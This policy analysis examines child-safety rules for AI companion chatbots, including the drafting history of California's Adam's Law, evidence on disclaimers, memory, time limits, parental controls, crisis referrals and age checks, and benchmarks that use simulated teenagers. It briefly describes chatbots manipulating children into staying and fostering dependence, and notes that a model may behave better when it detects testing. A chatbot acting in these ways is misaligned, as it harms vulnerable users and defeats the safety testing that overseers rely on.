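Coglianese and Crum compare good regulation to a dog's leash, which allows some freedom of movement but protects other people only while someone holds it. They warn that companies may relax their efforts if the regulator stops paying attention, so the regulator needs money, technical tools and skilled staff. US attorneys general have many other laws to enforce and may struggle to supervise companies this closely.

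### Paperwork and pollution

One objection is that companies will produce documents instead of making their chatbots safer. Fraser and colleagues, who admire Australia's code, acknowledge that any process-based regulation may turn into box-ticking.

Some of the best evidence on the objection that process requirements produce only paperwork comes from laws on toxic chemicals. By the 1990s, 14 US states, including Massachusetts and New Jersey, had passed laws requiring manufacturing plants to study how they used toxic chemicals and plan ways to use or release less. The laws generally didn't require plants to carry out their plans, so if the objection is right, the laws should have achieved nothing.

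In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear, an environmental economist at Duke University, followed tens of thousands of industrial plants over time and compared those in states with planning laws to those elsewhere. The laws reduced reported toxic releases by roughly 30%, and plants covered by them were also more likely to take steps to cut pollution at its source. But the effect seems to have lasted only about six years.

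This is good evidence that mandatory planning can work. The fading effect also fits Coglianese and Crum's warning about declining effort, although plants may have made the cheap improvements first and then run out.

The result might not carry over to chatbots. A plant that wastes less of a chemical buys less of it, so planning can reveal changes that save money. A chatbot operator that studies its risks may find that the flattery that worries its safety staff also keeps customers subscribed. Its plan would then recommend a change that costs money, and a company is less likely to carry out such a plan.

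The plants also had to report their releases to a public federal inventory every year. These self-reported figures could be wrong, but they let neighbours, officials and eventually Bennear see whether pollution was falling. Chatbot operators publish no comparable figure for harmful replies. Without one, a researcher in 2035 would find it very hard to repeat her study for Adam's Law. Requiring operators to publish results from a common test would provide some of the missing data, even if the law set no pass mark.

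### Power over people who are attached

Fraser and colleagues think that even a well-run process requirement would miss the power a company has over people when millions of them are attached to its chatbot. Risk assessments deal with particular dangers, such as self-harm content or a manipulative feature, but a company can use this power without the chatbot producing any reply that an inspector would flag.

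When OpenAI made ChatGPT less emotionally expressive after several deaths, some users protested and described a sense of loss. OpenAI then restored some features while strengthening its safety measures. Replika's attempt to reduce dependence had similar effects. Both companies had safety reasons for their changes, but the changes also showed that one company can alter overnight what many people experience as a relationship.

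A company could use the same power to make money. Suppose a man has talked to the same companion every evening for two years, and the operator triples his subscription price. The chatbot passes every test of its outputs because each reply is kind. A risk assessment focused on self-harm, sexual content and privacy might not mention pricing. Yet the man is in a much weaker position than someone whose music service becomes more expensive, because he can't get the same companion from a competitor.

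Fraser and colleagues attribute this to operators' incentives rather than to unusually bad companies. Operators earn money from users' attention and the personal information they reveal, while users, families and public services deal with the distress and isolation. They compare the problem to factory pollution, which harms the neighbours while the factory keeps the profit.

Fraser and colleagues propose an open-ended duty of care with two parts. Operators would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. The first part resembles the ordinary law of negligence. The second is much more demanding, and closer to what a trustee owes a beneficiary. They justify the proposal on the principle that people who benefit from others' reliance on them take on obligations in return. They find this principle in many areas of law, including employment and consumer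 law.

The duty would add to specific rules rather than replace them. Regulators and companies could write guidance together on how to comply, but following a checklist wouldn't be enough to prove that a company had met its duty. A crisis line number on the screen, for example, wouldn't excuse an operator that knew its chatbot was also discouraging a child from talking to her parents.

Companies would press for something more definite than a general duty of care. Fraser and colleagues say this already happened in the UK, where the government first aimed for a broad duty of care for online platforms. Under pressure to specify what the duty required, Parliament passed fairly specific rules that protect companies from liability if they comply. They answer that courts have long used open-ended concepts such as reasonableness and unconscionability. Unconscionability broadly prevents one party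 from exploiting another's special weakness. Fraser and colleagues leave the details of the duty to later work.

The first part of the duty seems workable, since courts apply similar tests to doctors, drivers and manufacturers. The second is harder to defend. If a widower enjoys talking to a chatbot for four hours every evening, it isn't clear whether his best interests require the operator to interrupt him. A judge might reasonably hesitate to decide that for him, and an operator that profits from his use is badly placed to decide it fairly. The duty would be easier to apply to children, because the law already lets adults weigh a child's interests against the child's wishes.

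Coglianese and Crum's doubts about liability apply to both parts. They point out that broad, unmeasurable principles work much like liability when a regulator makes them legally binding, because a company learns what they mean after someone accuses it of breaking them. A family would also need time and money to sue. These problems would be smaller if a regulator enforced the duty and published its decisions, as Australia's new Act may allow.

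### Eleven days in California

For eleven days in August 2026, the bill that became Adam's Law contained a general duty. The 17 August version, as published by CalMatters, required every operator to ensure that its chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor". The covered harms, which included physical injury and severe psychological harm, were much the same as in the final law.

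The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of provisions in the 25 June version of the bill does not include the duty. Neither the official summary nor the operative sections of the law that Governor Newsom signed include it either. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), the Assembly amended the bill on 17 August and again on 28 August, then passed it on 31 August. No committee or chamber voted on the bill as a whole while the duty was in it.

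Other parts of the bill changed on the same dates.

| Subject | 25 June | 17 August | 28 August and final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty to minors | None | No unreasonable risk of covered harm | None |
| Risk assessment | Every year, using data from actual use | Before a new or substantially modified release, summarising any evaluations | Same as 17 August |
| Duty to reduce risks | Any child safety risk | No separate requirement | Only risks identified in the assessment |
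| Damages for families | Actual and punitive | Actual and punitive | Actual only, and only for breaches of certain rules |
| First independent audit | 180 days after the attorney general adopts audit rules | By July 2027 | By January 2029; smaller operators by 2032 |

This sequence suggests that the drafters first replaced a detailed process requirement with a lighter one backed by a general duty. They then removed the duty and restored only part of the detailed requirement. The final law requires an operator to reduce only the risks that its own assessment identifies. An operator that never checks whether its chatbot encourages disordered eating may therefore have no obligation to reduce that risk. The general duty would have given it a reason to check, because a court could have asked what a careful operator would have found.

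The wording on harmful replies also became weaker. The 17 August version required reasonable measures "that prevent" the listed replies, while the final law requires reasonable measures "to prevent" them. A court could have read the earlier wording as requiring results, but the final wording requires only an effort to prevent those replies.

The published accounts of the negotiations don't explain why the duty was dropped. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI worked with the bill's authors, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part. A source described moments of "intense negotiation" but could not disclose which points were most contentious. In a California State Senate press release, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks said that the bill's authors had negotiated for months and "held the line on the essential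 safeguards". OpenAI supported the final bill.

Company pressure is a plausible explanation. It fits what Fraser and colleagues say about the UK, and an open-ended duty combined with punitive damages would have worried company lawyers. But the drafters may also have decided that the duty added too little to the specific rules to be worth defending.

The amendments also narrowed who has to comply. According to Forlini, Anthropic negotiated an exemption from most of the law because it doesn't allow users under 18. The 17 August duty had no exception for adults-only operators. If a 15-year-old had got past such an operator's age check and come to harm, the family could have argued that the risk was unreasonable.

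Families can still sue for negligence, since Adam's Law preserves duties that arise under other laws. But they may first have to persuade a court that the operator owed their child a duty, which is disputed in the Raine case. The August wording would have settled that question for children in California.

### Colorado's test of reasonable measures

"Reasonable measures" appears throughout the state laws, usually without a definition. In August 2026, Colorado's attorney general proposed rules for judging an operator's measures by the availability, effectiveness, testing and monitoring of its safeguards. The final wording may differ, but these four factors would make an open-ended standard much easier to apply.

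Suppose a chatbot tells a 14-year-old that it will be miserable if she logs off. Under the proposed factors, an investigator could ask whether the operator could have used a better filter, how often its existing filter works, whether it tested the filter on similar conversations and whether it kept checking after release. An operator with good answers might escape liability for one bad reply, though it would be liable under a literal reading of New York's second law.

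Because this standard considers which filters are available, it would rise as filters improve, much like Colorado's "technically feasible" standard for sexual content. It also considers whether a filter is effective, which an operator can hardly show without estimating how often the filter fails. Operators would therefore need to measure failures, even though the standard sets no maximum failure rate. After several cases, lawyers might be able to say roughly what failure rate is acceptable.

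Until then, a small company won't know whether a filter that misses 10% of manipulative replies is good enough. It could also choose an easy test and report an impressive result, as it could under Adam's Law. The attorney general could address both problems by publishing a standard set of test conversations and stating what result would normally count as effective. Colorado would then have something close to an outcome requirement, though an operator that missed the target could still argue its measures were reasonable.

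## Do the safeguards named in current laws work?

Most of the evidence on the safeguards in chatbot laws comes from studies of adults, or of games, gambling and social media. Research on minors who use chatbots is scarce, and little of it tests a safeguard in the form a law requires.

In the table, "supported" means that a trial or benchmark found that the safeguard at least partly works. "Unsupported" means that the best evidence shows no clear benefit but doesn't rule one out.

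| Safeguard | Verdict | Direct evidence on minors and chatbots | Borrowed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Unsupported, and possibly harmful to isolated users | An experiment with written transcripts; Reddit posts | An experiment with adults and a political chatbot |
| Memory off by default | Unsupported as a way to reduce attachment | Reddit posts | Randomised trials, not focused on minors |
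| Break reminders | Apparently untested on chatbots | Little or none | Pop-up messages in online gambling |
| Session and daily limits | Unsupported | Little or none | Limits on gaming in China and South Korea |
| Parental controls | Unsupported where parents must switch them on | Interviews with parents and experts | Take-up on social media |
| Crisis-line referrals | Supported in part | Individual cases | A randomised trial on a mental health app |
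| Age assurance | Supported for telling children from adults over 25, weak around 18 | Little or none | Laboratory tests on photographs |

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

The usual argument for these notices is that reminding people a chatbot isn't a person will make them less attached to it, which assumes that they forget.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a notice that was hard to miss. In July 2026 they had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no label, and another saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it, both marking the content as AI-generated. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it. The label also didn't make people feel noticeably colder towards the chatbot, and the experiment was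 large enough to rule out a change in that feeling of more than about 5 points in 100.

Almost 98% of people recalled the label afterwards, so they had seen it. It probably failed because they already knew that they had talked to an AI, as did at least 98% of every group, including the one without a label.

A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which showed that it was trying to persuade them and hide the fact. This cut the shift in opinion to 6.3 points and made people rate the chatbot about 5 points colder. So a notice can work if it gives users new information. A companion app could disclose that it earns more when users stay subscribed longer. The study doesn't show whether that would weaken an attachment formed over several months, because participants had only a short political conversation.

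The best direct evidence on minors is more encouraging, but it comes from changing a chatbot's whole manner rather than adding a notice. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15 two conversations about classmates ignoring a student's ideas. In one, the chatbot said it cared and was proud of the student. In the other, it mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings and talked about what many students go through. The children rated the warm chatbot 3.62 out of 5 for emotional closeness and the impersonal one 2.83.

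Only one line in the impersonal conversation says that an AI has no feelings. The two conversations also differ in the chatbot's tone and in some of the student's lines, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the disclaimer. It is much better evidence for something like ARI's non-personified default than for a notice every three hours. The children were reading someone else's conversation, and a child who has confided in a chatbot for months may react differently.

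The impersonal style may also have drawbacks. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in how helpful the children rated the two chatbots, but the average scores were 4.29 for the warm one and 3.88 for the impersonal one. That gap is wider than the significant gap in trust, so the result does not show that the two were equally helpful. Of the 253 children who gave a clear answer, 67% preferred the warm chatbot and 14% the impersonal one. Those who preferred the warm one had worse family relationships, on average, than those who preferred the impersonal one, so the children legislators most want to protect may be the most likely to leave for a warmer app.

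Teenagers who are already attached to a companion chatbot seem to know that it is artificial. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about chatbot relationships that a classifier had judged likely to come from 13- to 17-year-olds. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, a sense of obligation, grief or distress. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the sample can't show how common these feelings are, and some of the posters may have been adults. But the posts are hard to reconcile with the idea that attached users only need to be reminded that the chatbot isn't human.

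Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users* points out that the EU's disclosure duty may not even apply to such users, because it exempts cases where it is obvious that the user is talking to an AI.

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, go further and argue that reminders could do harm. They made the case in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. A reminder might therefore encourage them to confide more, and confiding tends to strengthen attachment.

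A lonely user may also find it painful to be reminded that the one companion they can count on isn't a person. Interviewed by Higley (2026) in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, Campos-Castillo raised the more extreme possibility that a wish to join the chatbot in its own reality might draw some vulnerable users towards suicide. According to UW-Milwaukee, one young person who died had expressed such a wish in a final message.

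This hypothesis is drawn from research on loneliness and self-disclosure, and it still needs to be tested in a trial. If Rauchfleisch and Jungherr are right that a label conveys almost nothing, it may also do little harm. But their participants weren't relying on the chatbot for company, so the result is weak evidence that a label would be harmless to an isolated 14-year-old.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would keep reminders, but they want researchers to find out how to word them and when to pause them. A fixed timer doesn't allow pauses. According to Higley, New York's notice must state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", and because it is due after three hours, it could appear moments after a user has described feeling suicidal. Legislators could easily reduce that risk by letting operators postpone the notice during a crisis.

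### Memory switched off by default

Turning memory off is supposed to make a chatbot less like a friend. The closest test of this is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one randomly chosen group, the chatbot received a summary of the earlier conversations. For the control group, it started afresh every day. For a third group, it drew on a questionnaire the participant had filled in beforehand.

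Memory made almost no difference to closeness. Averaged over the five days, the groups with and without it differed by 0.03 standard deviations. In a test of over-reliance, participants in the memory group were also no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from an AI.

Memory may have led people to reveal more about themselves. The number of personal disclosures rose from day to day in both groups, but faster in the memory group, which averaged 3.34 against 3.04 in the control group. The difference in averages narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers had not planned this analysis. Participants didn't report sharing more, so if the effect is real, they may not have noticed it.

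These results are a fairly good reason to doubt that memory makes people attached within a week, but they are much weaker evidence about its effects over a year. The chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, so participants experienced at most four days of memory. The trial was also designed to detect moderate effects rather than very small ones. The chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional tone in a pilot, and the researchers then instructed every version not to do so. An app that sells romantic role-play has little reason to give its chatbot the same instruction, and memory might matter more in such an app.

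An earlier randomised trial that Akbulut and colleagues describe also found that memory had no effect on users' social and emotional health, but made users more likely to see the AI as a friend rather than a tool. Lawmakers worried about simulated friendship could cite the second finding, though it concerns what users thought of the chatbot, not whether they were worse off.

Memory also has benefits that a ban would remove. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), a switch for turning memory on or off made no significant difference to how helpful people expected a chatbot to be for emotional support, but some participants commented that memory made them feel heard or saved them from starting over each time. Memory also made people feel less protected, and one participant preferred to vent without anyone storing what they said.

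If a companion loses its memory, that may itself upset teenagers who already use it. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that memory gives users a shared past with a chatbot, and that users can experience forgotten details or a changed model as a disruption to the relationship. They recommend letting users control the memory. If California's operators apply the new default to existing accounts, some children may find in July 2027 that their companion no longer remembers them. Warning them and making the change gradually would probably help, but the evidence for both comes from teenagers' accounts rather than a trial.

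Turning memory off by default is easier to defend as a privacy measure. If children reveal more to a chatbot that remembers them, and the company keeps what they reveal, the default limits how much a leak could expose. The evidence for this benefit is tentative, but better than the evidence that the default reduces attachment.

### Break reminders and time limits

A break reminder leaves the choice to the user, and people who have been absorbed in something for hours tend to carry on. The closest large test comes from online gambling. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) studied messages that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on a slot machine. Only 0.67% of the gamblers who saw a simple message stopped playing. A longer message that added a comparison with other players doubled this, but only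 to 1.39%.

Gamblers who have played 1,000 games in a row are an unusual group, and a teenager chatting after dinner may be easier to interrupt. But companion chatbots hold personal conversations, which may make them harder to leave than a slot machine. If reminders worked about as well for chatbots as they did for these gamblers, they would shorten roughly one long session in a hundred.

Reminders also address only the time a child spends chatting. *Beyond Her* (2026) tracked the moods of people who used role-play companions and found that nearly 44% of vulnerable users had lower and more volatile moods during and after use. It warns that some of the risk may unfold after a user stops chatting, when a reminder can't help. Some of these users might have been getting worse anyway, so the finding doesn't prove that the companions were responsible.

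Hard limits force a pause, but a study of China's limits on minors' gaming found no evidence that they reduced heavy play. From November 2019, minors in China could play online games for only 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023), Zendle and colleagues examined more than seven billion hours of play from before and after the change. Accounts became 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week, an increase the researchers considered too small to matter. They also found no reduction after China introduced much tighter limits in 2021.

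This study's main weakness is that the data didn't identify which accounts belonged to children. If minors played less while adults played as much as before, the total might not have shown the change. The data also covered only part of the games market. The study is therefore good evidence that the limits produced no visible fall in heavy gaming overall, but weaker evidence that children ignored them.

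From 2011, South Korea barred children under 16 from online computer games between midnight and 6 am. Using national surveys of adolescents, Choi and colleagues concluded in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleep Duration in Korean Adolescents* (2018) that the policy had practically no effect on how much the targeted group used the internet. The ban exempted most smartphone games, which became far more popular in those years. South Korea abolished the ban at the start of 2022.

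Chatbots differ from games in ways that could make limits work better or worse.

Time limits could work better for companion chatbots than for games because a companion is harder to replace. A child who runs out of time in one game can find a similar one, but a child attached to a particular character can't get that character from another company. The two-hour cap might restrict use by those children, but it would do so much less for children who want someone to talk to and don't mind which chatbot answers.

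California's cap will likely be harder to enforce than China's limits on gaming, because it will depend on less thorough age checks. China ties game accounts to real names, and players still got around the limits, for example by borrowing an adult's account.

Interrupting a conversation can also do more damage than interrupting a game. A limit without an exception for emergencies could cut off a child who has just started to describe abuse, and a child in distress may not wait until the next day for a reply.

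Time may be the wrong thing to limit. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot with each session, even though they used it for no more than 20 minutes a day. California's daily limit for children is two hours, six times as long. In two of the groups, one with chatbot memory and one without, people also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. If such short daily use is enough to cause these changes, a two-hour cap won't prevent them, though it could still protect sleep and homework.

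### Parental controls

Parental controls can help only children whose parents use them, and on social media few parents do. In January 2024 Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told a US Senate committee that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and that about 400,000 of them (2%) had linked their accounts to a parent's. News coverage of the deaths might persuade more parents to set up controls on chatbots, but the rate would have to rise far above 2% to cover most children.

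If only 2% of parents linked their accounts under Adam's Law, the law's default settings would apply unchanged to the other 98% of children.

Even parents who use controls may get less from them than they expect. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research and finds that restriction and monitoring have had limited success online. It also cites evidence that heavy surveillance damages trust between parents and teenagers. In one study of children's reviews of parental control apps, 76% of the reviews gave one star. Children reviewing an app that restricts them are not a neutral sample, but their complaints matter if resentment leads them to hide what they do.

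Yu and colleagues showed excerpts from young people's real conversations on Character.AI to eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology. The parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or a flirtatious remark as high risk, while the experts looked for patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm. The parents wanted notifications about a wide range of subjects, including sex, drugs and bullying, but the experts preferred to involve adults only in a crisis.

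These are preferences, and the interviews can't show which approach keeps children safer. The experts' caution still seems sensible, because a teenager who expects a parent to hear about every awkward question will probably stop asking. ITIF supports parental controls but has a similar worry about the CHATBOT Act. It says the logs of children's conversations collected under the bill could endanger children whose parents don't have their interests at heart.

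### Crisis-line referrals

Crisis referrals have the best evidence of any technique the laws require, but most of that evidence is about how to make a referral rather than whether to make one. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock ran a randomised trial on the mental health app Koko, published in the *Journal of Consulting and Clinical Psychology* in 2019. When software detected that a user was in crisis, the app offered crisis services. Half of the users also received a short automated exchange designed to overcome barriers to using them. Among people who answered a follow-up a few hours later, those who received the exchange were 23% more likely to have used a crisis service.

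Most users didn't answer the follow-up, and the results rely on self-reports from those who did. The trial also compared an ordinary referral with a better one, so it can't show how much an ordinary referral achieves. Only about a fifth of the users in crisis had said they were very likely to use the services offered, which gives some reason for pessimism.

Most of the laws require something close to the ordinary referral. Oregon requires an additional intervention when a user remains in crisis, which is vaguely worded but closer to what helped in the trial. A more specific law could require the chatbot to ask what is stopping the user from calling, then help with that. A teenager who is afraid that a counsellor will ring her parents needs a different answer from one who dislikes talking on the phone.

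The Raine case shows the limits of repeating a referral. OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals in that case, and after the first 20 or 30 had no visible effect, there was little reason to expect much from another. One case can't show whether referrals help most people.

Referrals could do harm if the chatbot gives a hotline number and then refuses to talk. Parents and experts in the study by Yu and colleagues favoured "soft stops" over abrupt refusals. ITIF suggests letting chatbots that have met clinical standards discuss suicide more freely than general assistants that haven't. That seems better than one rule for both, provided someone checks that the standards are met.

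Requiring a referral is reasonable despite these gaps, because it costs operators very little and a modest rise in the number of people who reach a counsellor would justify it. However, the evidence does not show that a referral is sufficient.

### Age assurance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that estimates age from a photograph of a face. One of its tests, "Challenge 25", imitates a shop that asks anyone who looks under 25 for identification. In NIST's *innovatrics 003*, a false positive is a person below the age limit whom the software judges old enough.

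Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the best algorithm in the 15 May 2026 results had a false positive rate of 1.7% on this test, give or take one percentage point. At that rate, about 17 in every 1,000 children would get through. According to ITIF, the vendor Yoti has reported a 99.3% success rate with 13- to 17-year-olds, which is roughly in line with the test result. Average errors and the differences between demographic groups are also shrinking.

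These good results depend on the seven-year margin between 18 and 25. Many adults aged 18 to 24 will look under 25 and have to prove their age another way, but without the margin the software is much less reliable. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, reports average errors of about 3 to 5.5 years, so a 16-year-old could be judged to be 19 and treated as an adult. Such errors are also too large for sorting children into California's brackets of 13 to 15 and 16 to 17. California mostly avoids this problem by relying on an age signal from the phone, but that signal is presumably only as accurate as the age someone entered during setup.

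Laboratory results may also overstate how well the software works. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithms that NIST tests as prototypes. NIST's test doesn't include the checks that a real service needs to tell a live face from a picture of one, or the fallback for people who fail. A test of age estimation alone therefore doesn't measure how often a child could get through by holding up a photograph of an older cousin.

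Some operators estimate age from behaviour instead. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that ChatGPT would predict whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18 and apply extra safeguards if so. It uses signals such as how long the account has existed and when the person uses it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were given the teenage version and had to confirm their age, some with an official ID or a selfie video.

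The error rate can't be calculated from complaints, but some mistakes of this kind are unavoidable when most users are adults. For example, on a service with 900,000 adults and 100,000 children, a predictor that classifies 95% of each group correctly would flag 95,000 children and wrongly flag 45,000 adults. Almost a third of the people in the teenage version would then be adults, and 5,000 children would still be treated as adults. The operator could catch more of those children by flagging more accounts, but it would then have to ask even more adults for their documents.

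The accuracy of age checks also matters less if children can get around them. After Louisiana and other states required age checks on pornography sites, some users hid their location with VPNs and others moved to sites that ignored the law, according to Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025). Sites that didn't comply also gained many British visitors in the month after the UK began enforcing its rules. This evidence covers users of all ages, so it doesn't show how many children switched sites.

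A teenager blocked by a chatbot's age check could instead use an offshore service or download a model and run it at home. A downloaded model may have no age check, time limit or crisis referral. To judge whether an age check protects children, a regulator would have to find out what blocked children use instead.

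## Can harm to children be measured well enough to write into law?

Researchers can now measure fairly well how a chatbot replies to a simulated child. They know much less about what happens to real children who talk to one for months, since nearly all the studies that follow users over time recruit adults. A legislature that wants a numerical limit therefore has far more evidence for setting one on bad replies than on loneliness or self-harm.

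### Tests with simulated teenagers

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with a language model that played a teenager aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and the researchers split each one into versions that differed only in how the teenager behaved. For example, if the chatbot suggested telling a parent, the teenager agreed in one version and refused in another. Another language model graded the chatbots' replies against 22 criteria developed with clinicians.

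The researchers ran the scenarios with and without instructions that gave the user's age, put safety first, and told the chatbot to avoid romance and emotional dependence. The instructions cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but the improvement was very uneven.

| Subject of the failure | No special instructions | Instructions for a teenage user |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
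| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Response to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

A reply can fail because it leaves out something the clinicians expected, such as a question about immediate danger, so a failure rate of 75% doesn't mean that the chatbots encouraged self-harm in three quarters of these conversations. The instructions worked much better at preventing prohibited behaviour, such as romance, than at getting the chatbot to recognise a hint.

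These figures depend heavily on small choices about how to count failures. With the special instructions, 15% of replies failed on emotional dependence and another 67% only partly met the criterion, so the failure rate would be 82% under a law that required fully adequate replies. Mock and colleagues also count a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any version of that scenario, so adding versions can raise the rate but not lower it. This is probably one reason their overall figure of 43.3% is about twice the rates in the conversations they used to compare reactions to an offer of help, which were 19.9% when the teenager accepted and 23.7% when the teenager declined.

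Peart and colleagues' results depend just as heavily on the standard a reply has to meet. They sent six models the same scripted messages in more than 7,400 conversations and sorted the final replies into five levels, from ignoring the user's distress to putting safety ahead of the task. When signs of distress emerged gradually, GPT-5.5 suggested support or did better in 71% of conversations but met the support workers' full standard in only 3%. For the most serious signs of psychosis and domestic abuse, that standard required the chatbot to set the task aside. Peart and colleagues tested the models without the instructions and filters that companies add to their apps, so a child using ChatGPT might get better or worse replies.

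A chatbot can also do well on one test and badly on another. Without special instructions, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest failure rate of the 18 chatbots in *SAFE-Teen*, at 62.4%. But *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as companions, and Gemini came second best, with unsafe behaviour in 6.7% of conversations. Gemini also played the user in that test, which may have affected its result. The results probably differ mainly because *SAFE-Teen* penalises missed warning signs, whereas *CompanionSafe* counts only harmful behaviour, such as manipulation. A law would have to specify which failure it limits, because no single score measures how safe a chatbot is for children.

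### Longer conversations

Liao and colleagues gave each model a character to play, such as a friend or partner, and had the simulated user push for a particular harmful behaviour. On average, 9.8% of conversations with a single reply were unsafe. The rate rose to 19.7% with three replies, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven. Only 16% of the unsafe seven-reply conversations were already unsafe at the first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed the other 84%.

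A longer conversation gives a chatbot more chances to fail, so this doesn't show that chatbots get worse with every reply. If each reply had independently carried a 9.8% risk, 51% of the seven-reply conversations would have been unsafe. A law that limits failures per conversation therefore has to specify how long a conversation is, or an operator could improve its score by running shorter ones.

*SAFE-Teen* provides better evidence that pressure weakens safeguards, because it compares conversations that were identical until the teenager reacted. When the teenager pushed back against a refusal instead of accepting it, failures on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points. With the special instructions, they still rose by 9.9 points. The instructions helped much more when the teenager turned down help from other people, reducing the rise in failures on emotional dependence from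 17.6 points to 1.6.

Even in *SAFE-Teen*, one of the longer tests, conversations last at most 20 exchanges. Peart and colleagues point out that real ones can run to thousands of messages over several weeks. A model may also behave better than usual if it detects that it is being tested.

The simulated children may not be realistic either. Clinicians rated the teenager in *SAFE-Teen* as mostly or very realistic in all 12 assessments, but no actual teenagers rated it. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) simulated children aged 7 to 11, and human raters judged 70% of a sample of its questions to be clearly child-like.

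*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by staff at the helpline Crisis Text Line, found no evaluation of chatbots' responses to suicide risk that was based on real conversations with young people. It also found that the latest models get near-perfect scores on existing benchmarks. *SAFE-Teen*, which came out three months later, is much harder.

### AI graders and clinicians

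These tests use language models as graders because 32,555 conversations are too many for people to read. Researchers check a grader by comparing some of its judgements with those of people or other models. They often report the agreement as kappa or alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Test | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE-Teen*, all judgements | Majority of three clinicians, 612 judgements | 91% |
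| *SAFE-Teen*, quality of replies only | Majority of three clinicians, 58 judgements | Alpha of 0.66 |
| Peart and colleagues | One of the researchers, 80 replies | Kappa of 0.93 |
| *CompanionSafe* | Human annotators | Kappa of 0.95 |

The 0.66 is the most relevant figure for a law, because it compares the grader with several clinicians on whether a reply was good enough. Most of the judgements behind the 91% were about whether a criterion applied. It is much easier to agree that a chat about exam stress doesn't involve an eating disorder than to agree on whether the chatbot handled the stress well.

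Agreement between AI graders is weaker evidence, since they may share blind spots. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), a study of child safety, three models from different companies agreed 85.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.69. *AICompanionBench* (2026) notes that few studies have tested AI graders on safety, and that most benchmarks only sort replies into safe and unsafe.

Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and the grader wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The grader would report about 51 failures per 1,000. Clinicians could correct this by checking every flagged conversation, but they would also have to read a sample of the unflagged ones to find failures the grader missed. *CAREBench* (2026), another child-safety benchmark, reduces such errors by setting its grader's cut-off to match human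 ratings as closely as possible. It deliberately doesn't measure excessive refusal.

Experts also disagree about how a chatbot should reply. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some put safety first and others gave more weight to keeping the person engaged or to cultural context. Agreement was higher in their own study, where two support workers independently chose the same expected response in 15 of 18 cases. In all 18, both expected the chatbot to at least suggest support. A legislature could adopt that minimum without deciding what an ideal reply looks like.

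### How many clean conversations are enough?

Suppose a state wants to be confident that a chatbot explains suicide methods to children in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. A regulator who sees no failures in *n* conversations can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

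As with the sample clause on self-harm, a good chatbot could fail the test by bad luck. If its true failure rate were 1 in 20,000, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 conversations without a failure.

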